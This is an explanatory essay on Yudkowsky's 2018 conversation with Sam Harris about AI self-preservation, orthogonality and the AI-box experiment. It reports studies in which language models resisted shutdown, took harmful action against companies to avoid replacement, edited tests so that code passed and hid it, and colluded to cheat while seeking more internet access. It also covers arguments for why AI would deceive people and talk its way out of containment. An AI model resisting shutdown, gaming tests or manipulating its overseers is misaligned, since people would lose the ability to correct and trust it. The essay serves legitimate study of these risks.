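# Yudkowsky's 2018 conversation with Sam Harris on whether AI would protect itself and resist being switched off

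## Whom was Yudkowsky answering, and can a very intelligent machine have a worthless goal?

On 6 February 2018, the neuroscientist and popular author Sam Harris released *AI: Racing Toward the Brink* (2018), an episode of his podcast about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It was episode 116 of the podcast, then called Waking Up and now Making Sense. His guest was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky calls himself a decision theorist, and works on how to build very capable AI that does a particular job without destroying the world as a side effect. MIRI posted a complete transcript on 28 February, titled *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*. For much of the two-hour conversation, Yudkowsky answers people who see nothing special to fear from AI.

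Harris and Yudkowsky begin by defining intelligence. Harris suggests that it is the ability to meet goals across a diverse range of environments, flexibly and not by rote. Yudkowsky accepts this and makes it more precise. If an agent ranks every possible outcome by how much it likes it, the agent is intelligent to the extent that its actions lead to outcomes higher in that ranking, or, in his phrase, "squeezing the measure of possible futures higher in your preference ordering". A *utility function* expresses such a ranking in numbers, giving each possible outcome a score that the agent acts to make as high as it can. A *final goal* is whatever the agent pursues for its own sake. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be AI that can learn and act across roughly the whole range of tasks that people can.

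*Alignment*, a term Yudkowsky takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, without destructive side effects. Those goals can be narrow, such as curing Alzheimer's disease while leaving the rest of the world intact, or as ambitious as creating a happy intergalactic civilization.

Yudkowsky says newcomers tend to get stuck on one of two doubts. Some respect intelligence and can easily imagine a very powerful machine, but cannot see why anything so clever would pursue something pointless. Others think of a computer as a lifeless thing that follows orders, so they expect pointless behaviour from it but doubt it could become so powerful. Harris matched each doubt to one of his earlier guests. The physicist David Deutsch holds that AIs will be our cultural descendants and will inherit our values. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson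 would simply unplug a misbehaving machine, or shoot it. Deutsch's doubt comes first because if clever machines arrive with decent values, there is much less reason to switch them off.

### Deutsch's case

Deutsch, who founded the quantum theory of computation, had talked to Harris in *Surviving the Cosmos* (2015; transcript published by Waking Up in 2016). His argument is more careful than Harris's summary. He argues that all computers, including brains, can carry out the same computations if they have enough memory and time, so no machine can think in a way that people can't. A machine can have more speed and memory, but people can use the same technology to get both. Deutsch considers any program that creates new knowledge a person. It has to begin from some culture, and he says, "We have no culture other than ours." Like a teenager, it will then change what it has inherited wherever it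 thinks it can improve it.

Deutsch also told Harris that the paperclip story presents morality as a hierarchy resting on a bottom layer that nothing can revise. He thinks no knowledge has such a layer. People are born with desires and aversions and begin correcting them at once. Some choose celibacy, and some jump out of aeroplanes for fun despite an inborn fear of heights.

Deutsch went further in print. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) contrasts an AGI with a chess program. Programmers improved chess programs by increasingly narrowing their search to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could decide to lose, play for the most interesting position, or invent a different game. Deutsch thinks this freedom is inseparable from the ability to solve unforeseen problems, so confining a mind to one line of thought makes it less capable. As evidence, he argues that for hundreds of thousands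 of years in prehistory, people with adequate brains produced almost no innovation because their cultures enforced conformity.

Only this last claim seriously threatens Yudkowsky's argument, which needs a single fixed goal and full competence to be possible in the same machine. But the evidence for the claim is thin. By Deutsch's own account, those cultures suppressed the wish to try anything new, and a machine bent on making more paperclips would have every reason to try new things.

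Harris asked Deutsch whether people could build a paperclip maximizer if they were stupid enough to try, and Deutsch agreed that nothing fundamental rules it out. He said our culture has ways of stopping such projects, though they are imperfect.

### What the paperclips stand for

Yudkowsky told Harris that the paperclip maximizer was never a story about somebody setting out to make one, which is the case that answer fits. As far as he knows, he invented the example on a mailing list, though he allows that it may have been the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits Bostrom. Yudkowsky was answering somebody who had asked what right people have to constrain things smarter than themselves, since such things would surely create something worthwhile. He sympathised with the sentiment but thought the prediction was false. He worried about an AI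 with a "randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happened to be a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip.

People retold this as a story about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, still tells it roughly that way, with people programming a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) to make as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky objects that the first AGI will come out of a research laboratory that is trying to build one, and that nobody there will be dumb enough to ask for paperclips. He expects a technical failure. Developers will find it hard to give a system a particular goal, keep that goal in place, and have the system carry it out in the real world, so they will get something arbitrary instead. "Paperclips" stands for any outcome that even the most broad-minded judge would find worthless.

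Deutsch's cultural safeguards do much less against this version. They might stop someone from foolishly telling an AI to make paperclips, but they offer little help to a laboratory that tried to give its AI a sensible goal and failed to notice that it had ended up with a different one.

### The argument for orthogonality

Yudkowsky defends the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The name refers to lines at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where one can move along one axis without changing position on the other. In his demanding version of the thesis, an agent can be arbitrarily intelligent, with no defect in its ability to reflect and no peculiar construction, and still pursue any tractable goal, meaning one that computation can make headway on. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, he separates the claim that such agents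 can exist from the stronger claim that their existence involves no difficulty beyond computing how to reach the goal. He argued for the thesis to Harris in roughly four steps.

1. No definition can settle what a system does when someone switches it on. Suppose a man announces that men are mortal by definition and that Socrates is a man. If Socrates then lives for a thousand years, all the man can do is take back the word "man". In the same way anyone may reserve the word "intelligent" for machines that are nice. A machine that is not nice will still be out there building Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture the energy of a star.

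2. Now let Omega, the stock name in philosophy papers for a powerful being who sets strange challenges, offer our civilization a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would become very good at making paperclips. They would also go on harvesting food and doing science, and a spacefaring civilization with the same offer would defend itself against hostile aliens, since the conquered make no paperclips.

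3. A machine that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same planning problem. The reason for wanting them plays no part in working out how to get them, so the machine could be as effective as the whole paid civilization.

4. To run such a machine takes only questions of fact. How many paperclips would result from this policy? Which policy would result in a very large number? If N is the number of paperclips and π a policy, the machine looks for a π that makes the expected value of N as high as it can, and then does what π prescribes. The word "should" appears nowhere in the procedure.

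The first step applies to Yudkowsky as well as his opponents. Harris remarks that if intelligence is simply the ability to meet goals, one can be agnostic about what the goals are. That is true, but by Yudkowsky's own rule it proves nothing about the machines people can actually build. The argument therefore depends mainly on the move from the second step to the third. That move can be questioned, because the civilization that Omega pays is full of people who want thousands of other things, and its good sense might depend on those wants.

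Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, makes a technical version of this objection. He argues that a mind that judged everything by one utility function would have to consider every possible obstacle to its paperclips, from termites to sunspots, and every strategy against each, which even a computer made of all the particles in the universe could not finish doing. Living things avoid this problem because they have many separate and partly conflicting preferences, which rule out most options before deliberation starts. Heylighen is right that no machine will ever find the best paperclip policy, but Yudkowsky's machine needs only good ones. A planner can ignore sunspots because it knows about them, and that knowledge does not require caring about anything except paperclips. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Yudkowsky and Harris discuss early on, learned Go and then chess with one architecture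 and reached the level of the best chess engines within a day, with winning as its only goal. But a board game is very different from the open world, so Heylighen's objection is weakened but not refuted.

Yudkowsky has a reservation about the word "orthogonality". He says that making a human being smarter may well change that person's values too. Some agents describe what they want differently as they get smarter, but a paperclip maximizer does not. His thesis is therefore about which kinds of minds can exist, and it does not settle which kind a given laboratory will end up with.

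Harris offered the example of a brilliant psychopath, but Yudkowsky rejected it because a listener who suspects that intelligence and values go together will ask whether the psychopath has a brain defect that a pill could fix. Harris admitted that he partly shares this suspicion. He considers the gap between "is" and "ought" specious, because he thinks moral questions are questions of fact about the experience of conscious creatures, and he expects intelligence and good values to converge in some areas. Even so, he granted that a system with a strange enough utility function could grow smarter without acquiring values that anyone would call good. He also pointed out that, on his view, questions of fact drive people's behaviour just as they drive the machine's. Yudkowsky replied that answers about happiness and flourishing can affect what humans do and say, whereas only answers about paperclips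 affect what a paperclip maximizer does. The two men could leave their disagreement about ethics unresolved, since the machine's behaviour does not depend on it.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) object to how the argument combines competence with fixed goals. They reduce the case for AI as a threat to human survival to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first needs *general* intelligence, the human kind and more of it, while the second needs *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has been given. On their account, the argument is invalid because it relies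 on this change of meaning.

Müller and Cannon think no single sense of "intelligence" works for both. A Go program has no information about anything beyond the board and threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it must reason about the world outside the game and realize, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They imagine an "AlphaGo+++" that has such thoughts, and ask why it would never also think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that some goals are better than others. People can have both kinds of thought, and a line between them looks arbitrary.

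In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, a reply published in *Analysis*, Dung (2024) argues that a superintelligence could well have every thought on the list. It could give the best available answers to moral questions and write excellent ethics papers, but it may lack a motive to act on those answers. If its only final goal is paperclips, changing that goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it has no reason to change the goal even though it can.

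The mathematician Olle Häggström had drafted a similar answer soon after Müller and Cannon's paper appeared. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) argues that a machine that wonders whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal needs some standard of "better", and the only standard it has is the number of paperclips. It would still switch goals if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and promised to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did, because switching would leave more paperclips. The machine would then have reflected on its final goal and given it up using only instrumental intelligence.

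Müller and Cannon might still argue that anyone who grasps a moral truth is motivated to act on it. Häggström concedes that his reasoning would mostly fail if an objective morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and knowing it compels obedience. He also admits that his reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. Dung is less worried. He argues that philosophers who hold that a sincere moral judgement always motivates are defining what counts as a sincere judgement. On their view, a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips was not judging sincerely. It would still have killed everyone, which is the same point Yudkowsky makes about Dyson spheres.

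Dung seems to have the stronger argument. Yudkowsky had said explicitly that the machine he described could reflect properly, so his thesis never required one that couldn't. Müller and Cannon end by acknowledging that they could be wrong, and they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage if people design or use it badly.

### From possible to likely

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers on AI risk for establishing that a hostile machine is theoretically possible and then proceeding as if they had shown it to be likely. Yudkowsky does have a reason for moving from possible to likely, which is that installing a goal is technically difficult, but in his answer to Deutsch he asserts this difficulty more than he argues for it.

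Dung offers some evidence for his view. In reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as possible. Almost any reward will work as long as it does not come too rarely, and the system can become extremely good at collecting a silly one. Game-playing programs, for example, have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely. Goal and skill plainly vary independently in such systems. Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could also produce the ability to handle complex tasks across the real world. If only a few could, general ability would limit which goals a system could have.

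Language models are a hard case for Yudkowsky's view. Deutsch predicted in 2019 that builders of AGI would have to give up training programs to meet a testable objective. Developers instead trained models to predict human writing, then applied reinforcement learning, and the results look a good deal like the cultural descendants he described. Heylighen concludes that orthogonality does not apply to language models. A model given the words "Killing innocent people is" will say that it is wrong, because that is how people write. A model asked to design a paperclip plant will not propose human flesh as a raw material; Heylighen puts the probability at zero. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) likewise points to language models' high moral understanding, which makes them less prone to exploit a badly specified request, but allows that goals may misgeneralize to some degree in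 novel conditions.

That deserves weight as a claim about what this kind of training tends to produce, and "randomly rolled" now looks like a poor description of a language model's goals. But zero is still too low, because human writing is full of liars and murderers, and a good predictor has to be able to continue their lines too. Dung's distinction also applies, since a model that finishes the sentence correctly has shown that it knows what people say about killing, but not what its own motives are.

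Evolution is the only completed example of a process that selected for a single thing and produced general intelligence. Harris observed to Deutsch in 2015 that no man spends all his time donating to sperm banks, although almost nothing would spread his genes more. Deutsch took this as proof that people outgrow their inborn programming. It supports Yudkowsky's view at least as much, since selection for offspring produced minds that want other things. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used the analogy with evolution when the host of Clearer Thinking asked him why helpful chatbots should not give us hope. However, the things people came to want are far from random, and most of them are nothing like a goal of making paperclips.

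*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives the thesis a more modest reading that withstands these objections. On this reading, training a system to be very good at finding means to ends does not guarantee that it has any particular final goal, including human welfare.

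## Why would a machine protect itself if nobody gave it a wish to survive?

Yudkowsky thinks a machine can have good reason to protect itself without any wish to survive. Almost any goal takes time to reach, and a machine that stops running halfway will not reach it. His remarks on this are scattered through MIRI's transcript, several of them in answers to questions about something else.

### The pieces of the argument

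Harris first makes the point that if people gave a machine the goal of curing Alzheimer's disease, many things would be incompatible with that goal, including people turning the machine off. Yudkowsky agrees and repeats Stuart Russell's line, "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead." A sufficiently intelligent system with the goal of bringing coffee already has an implicit strategy of not letting anyone switch it off. Yudkowsky adds the condition that nobody told the machine to do anything except bring the coffee. A machine that also had an instruction about its off switch would face a different problem.

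Later, Harris asks whether Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics could help. Yudkowsky thinks the difficulty lies elsewhere, and he illustrates it with a task that has no moral content: placing two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells but not their molecules. The task is physically possible but hard enough that an AI would have to invent new biotechnology. A machine with this goal could raise its chance of success by building other superintelligences, preventing its own shutdown, or putting giant fortresses around the strawberries. The fortresses could be useful even once the strawberries are on the plate, because a machine maximizing its probability of success can always find another small risk to remove.

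He says something similar about self-improvement. If people lose control of a very smart system, it will redesign itself, because a more capable system does better at almost anything.

This pattern is called *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different final goals lead to many of the same subgoals. An *instrumental subgoal* is something an agent pursues only because it helps with a final goal. Yudkowsky uses instrumental convergence to explain deception, after Harris asks why it isn't pure anthropomorphism to expect a machine to manipulate people. Suppose explorers on an alien planet find an enormous mechanism with what look like high-current superconductors inside. They could guess that something intelligent designed it without knowing what it is for, because efficient use of energy helps with goals as different as making paperclips, building giant diamonds, putting out the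 stars or keeping them burning.

Convincing people that you are friendly is useful in the same way. A conman who wants only money will still spread false beliefs to get it. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers objecting that nobody would do all the work of making a machine good at deception, and he replies that nobody would have to. A machine that can figure out how things work will also figure out people, and it will find that they give more resources to a machine they think is nice.

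Survival helps with even more goals than deception does, since deception is useful only when there is somebody to deceive. The idea was well known before the podcast. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney names Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) as its most prominent advocates. Omohundro called such subgoals "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody specifically counteracts them. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

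### When disabling the switch pays

Suppose a machine assigns a value of 1 to bringing the coffee and 0 to failing. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and nothing else can go wrong. The machine could disable the switch before it sets out, but that has a 1% risk of ruining the errand. Disabling the switch raises the expected value from 0.90 to 0.99, so the machine does it, even though it places no value on staying alive.

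Let *p* be the chance of shutdown, *r* the risk that comes with disabling the switch, *V* the value of success, and *c* any penalty the machine's goals attach to touching the switch. Disabling the switch serves those goals better than leaving it alone whenever (*p* − *r*)*V* is greater than *c*. Small changes in these values can change which choice is better.

| Situation | Leave the switch | Disable it |
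|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of shutdown, 1% risk in disabling | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Chance of shutdown falls to 0.5% | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| 10% chance of shutdown, penalty of 0.2 for touching the switch | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Same penalty, but success is worth 10 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| No penalty, but after a shutdown a replacement brings the coffee 95% of the time | 0.995 | 0.99 |

The penalty stands for anything else the machine cares about, and people have many such penalties. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. The fact that something is useful to an agent doesn't mean the agent will pursue it, let alone that it will do so when this would cause catastrophic harm to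 everyone else.

Thorstad is right about that, and the coffee example supports his point. But he also describes how such scruples could fail through "rapid swamping", in which an agent might value some achievable result so highly that it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. A penalty therefore has to grow with what the machine stands to gain. In the table, a penalty of 0.2 protects the switch when success is worth 1 but not when it is worth 10.

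### Does the drive have to come from somewhere?

The psychologist Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, have both argued that fears of this kind confuse intelligence with the survival instinct, which evolution produced. Natural selection favoured animals that struggled to stay alive, and humans inherited that instinct. Pinker and LeCun argue that machines have no such history, so they should have no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in.

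Russell answered LeCun in a public exchange in 2019 with a toy problem much like the coffee example. A machine gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the machine can stop that person. The best solution includes stopping the person, even though the machine has no instincts or emotions. LeCun replied that the machine would have no reason to protect itself once the coffee arrived, and that a designer would have to be very foolish to leave safeguards out of a powerful machine's objective.

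Russell's example answers the claim about evolution. The remaining disagreement is about engineering, specifically whether designers can reliably cancel an incentive they did not create on purpose. LeCun's point about the coffee works well for errands that clearly end, but less well for the strawberries, where there is always a little more certainty to gain.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made a different objection in March 2026 at the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*. The host was Neil deGrasse Tyson, who had told Harris he would simply unplug a misbehaving machine. Schmidt said that an AI system "doesn't set its own objective function" and that people decide what it wants. That may be true, but the coffee argument doesn't depend on the machine choosing its own objective. In Russell's example, a person chose the objective, and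 the machine had a reason to avoid shutdown because it couldn't achieve that objective if it was switched off.

Nate Soares, who was also on the panel, doubted that people do decide. When developers ask Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write a program that passes certain tests, it sometimes edits the tests to make them easier. If the user objects, it agrees that this was not what the user wanted, and then it may do the same thing again and hide it better. (The museum's transcript attributes this passage to Schmidt, but it is plainly Soares's argument.) Soares does not find this mysterious, since training a system to pass lots of tests could easily give it a tendency to make tests easier. Schmidt said the remedy was to tell the system to do all the steps, and that it would then follow them, but Soares replied that it would only sometimes do so.

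Six months before the debate, Soares and Yudkowsky discussed on Sam Harris' *Can We Survive AI?* (2025) whether AI could develop survival instincts. The edited tests show how a system can acquire a tendency that nobody requested. They are weaker evidence about survival instincts, because editing a test helps directly with what the training rewarded.

### How many goals favour survival?

Yudkowsky says that some strategies help with a very broad range of goals. Philosophers have tried to work out how broad that range is, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as a goal.

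In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. No outcome is more likely to please Sia than any other, and knowing how much Sia likes one outcome reveals nothing about the rest. If Sia faces a single choice between two actions with different consequences, it is equally likely to prefer either. That includes a choice between survival and shutdown, since as many possible desires favour shutdown as oppose it.

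The result is different when Sia makes a series of choices. Suppose Sia can take one prize today or wait for nine others, which it will see one at a time. Today's prize will be Sia's favourite only one time in ten, so Sia will probably wait. Random desires therefore make Sia more likely to choose actions that leave more choices open. This doesn't always lead to self-preservation, even though a machine that has shut down has no choices left. In Gallow's counterexample, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most of Sia's possible plans start with a round of roulette, so Sia will probably play.

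Gallow does accept one item on Bostrom's list. In many decisions, Sia is more likely to keep its desires than to change them, so it may resist a shutdown intended to change them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, disputes even this, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Tarsney's result is more favourable to Yudkowsky. He also starts with random goals, but he compares the sets of outcomes an agent can bring about, including the probabilities it can give them. A destroyed agent can't influence anything, so only one future is open to it. If it survives, it can usually get that same future by doing nothing, and it has other options. Survival is then at least as good as destruction for any goal, and strictly better for most. An agent in this position should even accept a small risk to survive,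 as the coffee machine does when it accepts a 1% risk of failure.

The two philosophers differ mainly over whether shutting down and staying on while doing nothing lead to the same outcome. Tarsney treats the outcomes as roughly the same, and admits that this is an idealization. Gallow lets Sia care about which of the two it did, and if such preferences are as likely as any others, survival no longer has an advantage. Yudkowsky's examples suit Tarsney's approach better, because coffee, strawberries and a cure for Alzheimer's are all results that someone has to bring about, and developers build machines to produce results. But this defence relies on knowing something about the machine's goals. The claim about "almost any goal" is reasonable for goals that a developer would train a machine to achieve, but doubtful if it covers almost any goal a possible mind could have.

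Tarsney also doubts how much anyone can predict from his result. Real options usually open some possibilities and close others. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable will want protection against the few terrible ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes poor will want a better chance at the few excellent ones, so no single measure of power predicts what both will choose. His result is more informative about an agent with a good chance of getting near-absolute power, which would be attractive for most goals, than about an agent surrounded by strong rivals, for which seeking power is risky and uses up resources.

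### What do current models do?

When Yudkowsky spoke to Harris in 2018, he could not point to a machine that understood what a shutdown was, but such machines now exist. In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 leading models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, interfered with the shutdown to complete the task. The rate reached 97% in one case, despite explicit instructions not to interfere.

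Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, suspected that the instructions were the problem. The models had been told to solve the maths problems and to allow a shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. The team built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counted the model as complying only if it went straight on to the step that would shut it down.

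With no warning about a shutdown, the model complied 7% of the time. Compliance rose to 84% when the team warned the model in its instructions that a shutdown might come and told it to allow it, and to 100% when they made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else. It stayed at 100% when they told the model that it would be wiped and replaced with a newer one. Under the clearer instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 trials. All three models complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the task.

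These results count strongly against an innate wish to survive, because such a wish should not disappear when the maths is done. They fit the coffee argument fairly well. Staying on is a useful subgoal only while the machine has something left to do, and Yudkowsky specified that its only instruction was to fetch the coffee. A member of the Palisade team later agreed that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks rather than a general motive to survive.

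But misunderstanding probably explains some of it too. In the version with a warning, Gemini's written reasoning mentioned that the shutdown might be part of the puzzle in 89% of the cases where it did not comply. A model that interprets its task as including getting around the shutdown is following its instructions as it understands them. The DeepMind team did not claim that its wording would work everywhere, and Palisade's own attempts at clearer instructions reduced the interference but did not end it.

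Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is harder to explain as a misunderstanding about which instruction comes first. The study placed 16 models in fictional companies and separately varied whether the company planned to replace the model and whether the company's goals conflicted with the model's. Some models acted against the company when their goals conflicted, even without a threat of replacement. In another version, the model had no explicit goal, and the only threat was replacement by a model that the company said had exactly the same priorities. Most models still took seriously harmful action to prevent it.

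If self-preservation is only a subgoal, it should be weak in that situation. In the coffee example, the machine has no reason to disable its switch if a replacement will probably finish the job. Some models doubted what the company had told them about the replacement, so resistance could still make sense as a means to an end. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical, or invented ethical rules that permitted it. Anthropic suspected that the behaviour came from a mixture of faulty reasoning, distrust of the set-up and some desire for self-preservation.

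That desire could plausibly come from imitation. Models learn from human writing, in which people rarely accept their own destruction calmly. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they had information that the scenario included other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying a human instinct to protect others, including strangers. Protecting a stranger does not help with one's own task, so this looks more like human behaviour than like the coffee machine's. If the models are copying humans, Pinker and LeCun were right that a survival instinct comes from evolution, but machines can acquire it from human writing.

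Evidence for the other kind of self-protection, as a means to an end, came from an incident during OpenAI's own evaluations in 2026. The evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research investigated more than 1,200 agents that had worked together to cheat on tasks which, by mistake, had no legitimate solution. Some agents gave up their own working environments to get information to the others. That would be strange if they had a strong wish to survive, but it makes sense if an agent's survival matters only as a means and the group can get further without it. Imitation could also explain the sacrifices, since human writing is full of them. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, also noticed that the agents worked hard to get themselves better internet access, often with no specific use in mind, because it might be useful to the group. Imitation explains this less naturally, and it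 is very close to what Yudkowsky had said about superconductors.

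## Why not simply switch it off?

A machine's reasons for staying on matter much less if people can always turn it off. Tyson's plan was to unplug or shoot a misbehaving AI. Harris put a more careful version to Yudkowsky, in which a sensible laboratory would build its AI in a "box", with no connection to the internet, the financial markets or anyone's bank records. Yudkowsky replied that a box would not protect people from something significantly smarter than they are.

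### The smarter party in the box

In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky asks what Tyson would do if he were in the box and something less intelligent were pointing a gun at him from outside. Tyson wouldn't order it to hand over its money and connect him to the internet, because it would laugh and shoot him. He would do better to work out how it thinks and then say something that gets him what he wants.

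This is a good answer to the plan as Tyson stated it. He meant to wait for a sign of trouble, but a machine that understood this would give none until the gun was no longer a threat. The plan still works against a machine that misbehaves openly while people can stop it.

Yudkowsky does not say how the machine would get out, and he thinks nobody should expect him to. He argues that people cannot foresee everything a smarter agent might try, so they don't know what is impossible for it. He calls this *cognitive uncontainability*. He allows exceptions where people can work through every possibility, as in tic-tac-toe, or where basic physics rules something out, provided that our physics is right. But the more complicated a system is, and the less people understand it, the more a smarter agent can do with it that looks like magic.

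Yudkowsky's example is explaining to people in the Middle Ages how to cool a room. They might understand wet towels, since evaporating water cools the room much as sweat cools the skin. But they would not recognize the design for an air conditioner with a compressor as a solution, and would find it no more promising than drawing a mystic pentagram, because it depends on laws they have never heard of. Yudkowsky thinks the human brain is similarly full of laws that nobody knows. People can already do a few odd things to it directly, such as creating optical illusions or triggering a seizure in someone with epilepsy by flashing images on a screen. A superintelligence might find many more.

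Earlier in the conversation, Yudkowsky pointed out that the best human Go players can't predict AlphaGo's moves, or they would play as well as it does, but they can predict that it will win. The comparison with a boxed AI is incomplete, because AlphaGo starts from a position that a good enough player can win, and nobody knows whether an AI with only a text channel does. Escape might be like the air conditioner, which medieval engineers could not have ruled out, or like a perpetual motion machine, which was as impossible then as it is now. Cognitive uncontainability is therefore a strong reason not to call a box safe, but a much weaker reason to think that the AI will escape.

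### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky tried to make an AI's escape more believable with a role-play, the *AI-box experiment*, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another to release it. A member of a mailing list had said that he could always refuse to let an AI out. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private text chat and pay him $10 if he hadn't released it after at least two hours. The man later sent the list a digitally signed message saying that he had let Yudkowsky out. The person who ran the list still could not imagine anything that would persuade him, even from a superintelligence. He played for $20 and also let Yudkowsky out.

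According to Yudkowsky's page about the experiment, these games took place in March and July 2002, with Nathan Russell and David McFadzean as the gatekeepers. The players agreed beforehand only on secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules after the second game, and he says he had already been following the ones for the AI's side.

Some of these rules make the AI's task harder. The AI player can't offer the gatekeeper real money or threaten him outside the game, and tricking him into typing the words of release doesn't count. The gatekeeper may resist however he likes, even by ignoring a good argument or dropping out of character. Other rules help the AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the minimum time, he decides alone, and he can't threaten to destroy the hardware if the AI argues for its freedom. If he demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce one,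 and both players must treat it as real.

Neither player may reveal what they said. Yudkowsky didn't want people to read the winning argument and decide it would never have worked on them. He told Harris only that he had no special trick and "just did it the hard way".

Yudkowsky won three of his five games. After he won the first two, people offered him thousands of dollars if he could get out, and he played three more. He won the first of these and lost the next two. He then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

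Yudkowsky wrote to the mailing list that people kept saying not even a superhuman AI could say anything to change their minds, and that he wanted the experiment to show they were wrong. A single release is enough to show this, at least for the person who had said it. The games are evidence that people are bad at predicting what might persuade them.

The games are much weaker evidence of how often a real AI would get out. On his own page, Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Hal Finney, another member of the list, asked how committed the gatekeepers had been and what they imagined would happen if they gave in. He suggested that other people should question gatekeepers in public before a game. In his reply of 8 July 2002, Yudkowsky promised to propose this next time and mentioned that the game with McFadzean had lasted about four hours. Because of the secrecy, nobody else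 can tell whether the arguments that worked in 2002 would work on a trained guard.

Both of Yudkowsky's losses came when real money was at stake. The gatekeeper who released him in the third game has said that he tried not to care about the money, and that he doubts Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. A guard at a real laboratory would have a very strong motive to keep an AI confined. But he would also have reasons to release it that no game can supply, since it might have a cure for cancer. The AI would also be smarter than Yudkowsky and could keep trying for years. Some of these differences make release less likely than in the games and others make it more likely, and five games are far too few to show which matter more. The same gatekeeper still supports confining advanced AI, which he considers a cheap precaution that would work best on systems only modestly smarter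 than people.

### What Tyson did next

A week after the episode came out, Tyson hosted a panel on AI in New York, the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2018). At the end, he told the audience about an "epiphany" he'd had two days earlier. He had said publicly that he didn't fear AI, and then he heard Harris put that remark to a guest whose name Tyson had forgotten. According to Tyson, the guest answered, "It gets out of the box every time."

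Yudkowsky says nothing like this when he and Harris discuss the box. He describes the two games of 2002. By 2018 he had also played two games that he lost. Tyson remembered the reasoning better than the words. He said a smarter machine would understand what he felt and wanted, and could convince him that he needed to let it out.

Tyson also gave an example in which some chimpanzees suspect that something bad will happen in a certain room, so they agree to stay out of it. People throw in a banana, the chimps go in after it, and the people catch them. This makes an AI's escape easier to imagine than the air conditioner example does, because the trick involves no unknown laws of nature. The chimps are familiar with bananas but don't foresee that one could be used as bait. Harris had similarly suggested to Yudkowsky that an AI might win over a researcher whose child had a terrible disease by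 finding a cure.

Tyson's view had hardened by the time he hosted the 2026 debate at the American Museum of Natural History. In his closing remarks, he wanted to keep the AI that produces new medicines, but he called the branch leading to superintelligence "lethal". He said nobody should build it and everyone should agree to this by treaty. He compared the situation to the Cold War, when both sides negotiated because they realized that a nuclear exchange would kill everyone.

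Eric Schmidt had told the same audience that there is plenty of evidence that a superintelligence "can be contained". He did not then describe the evidence, but said that human values have to shape the technology, and that people should stop and regulate it if those values don't shape it. Earlier he had predicted that other AI would control AI. An AI guard might resist the appeals to pity or greed that work on people, but developers would then face the same problem of making sure they could trust the guard.

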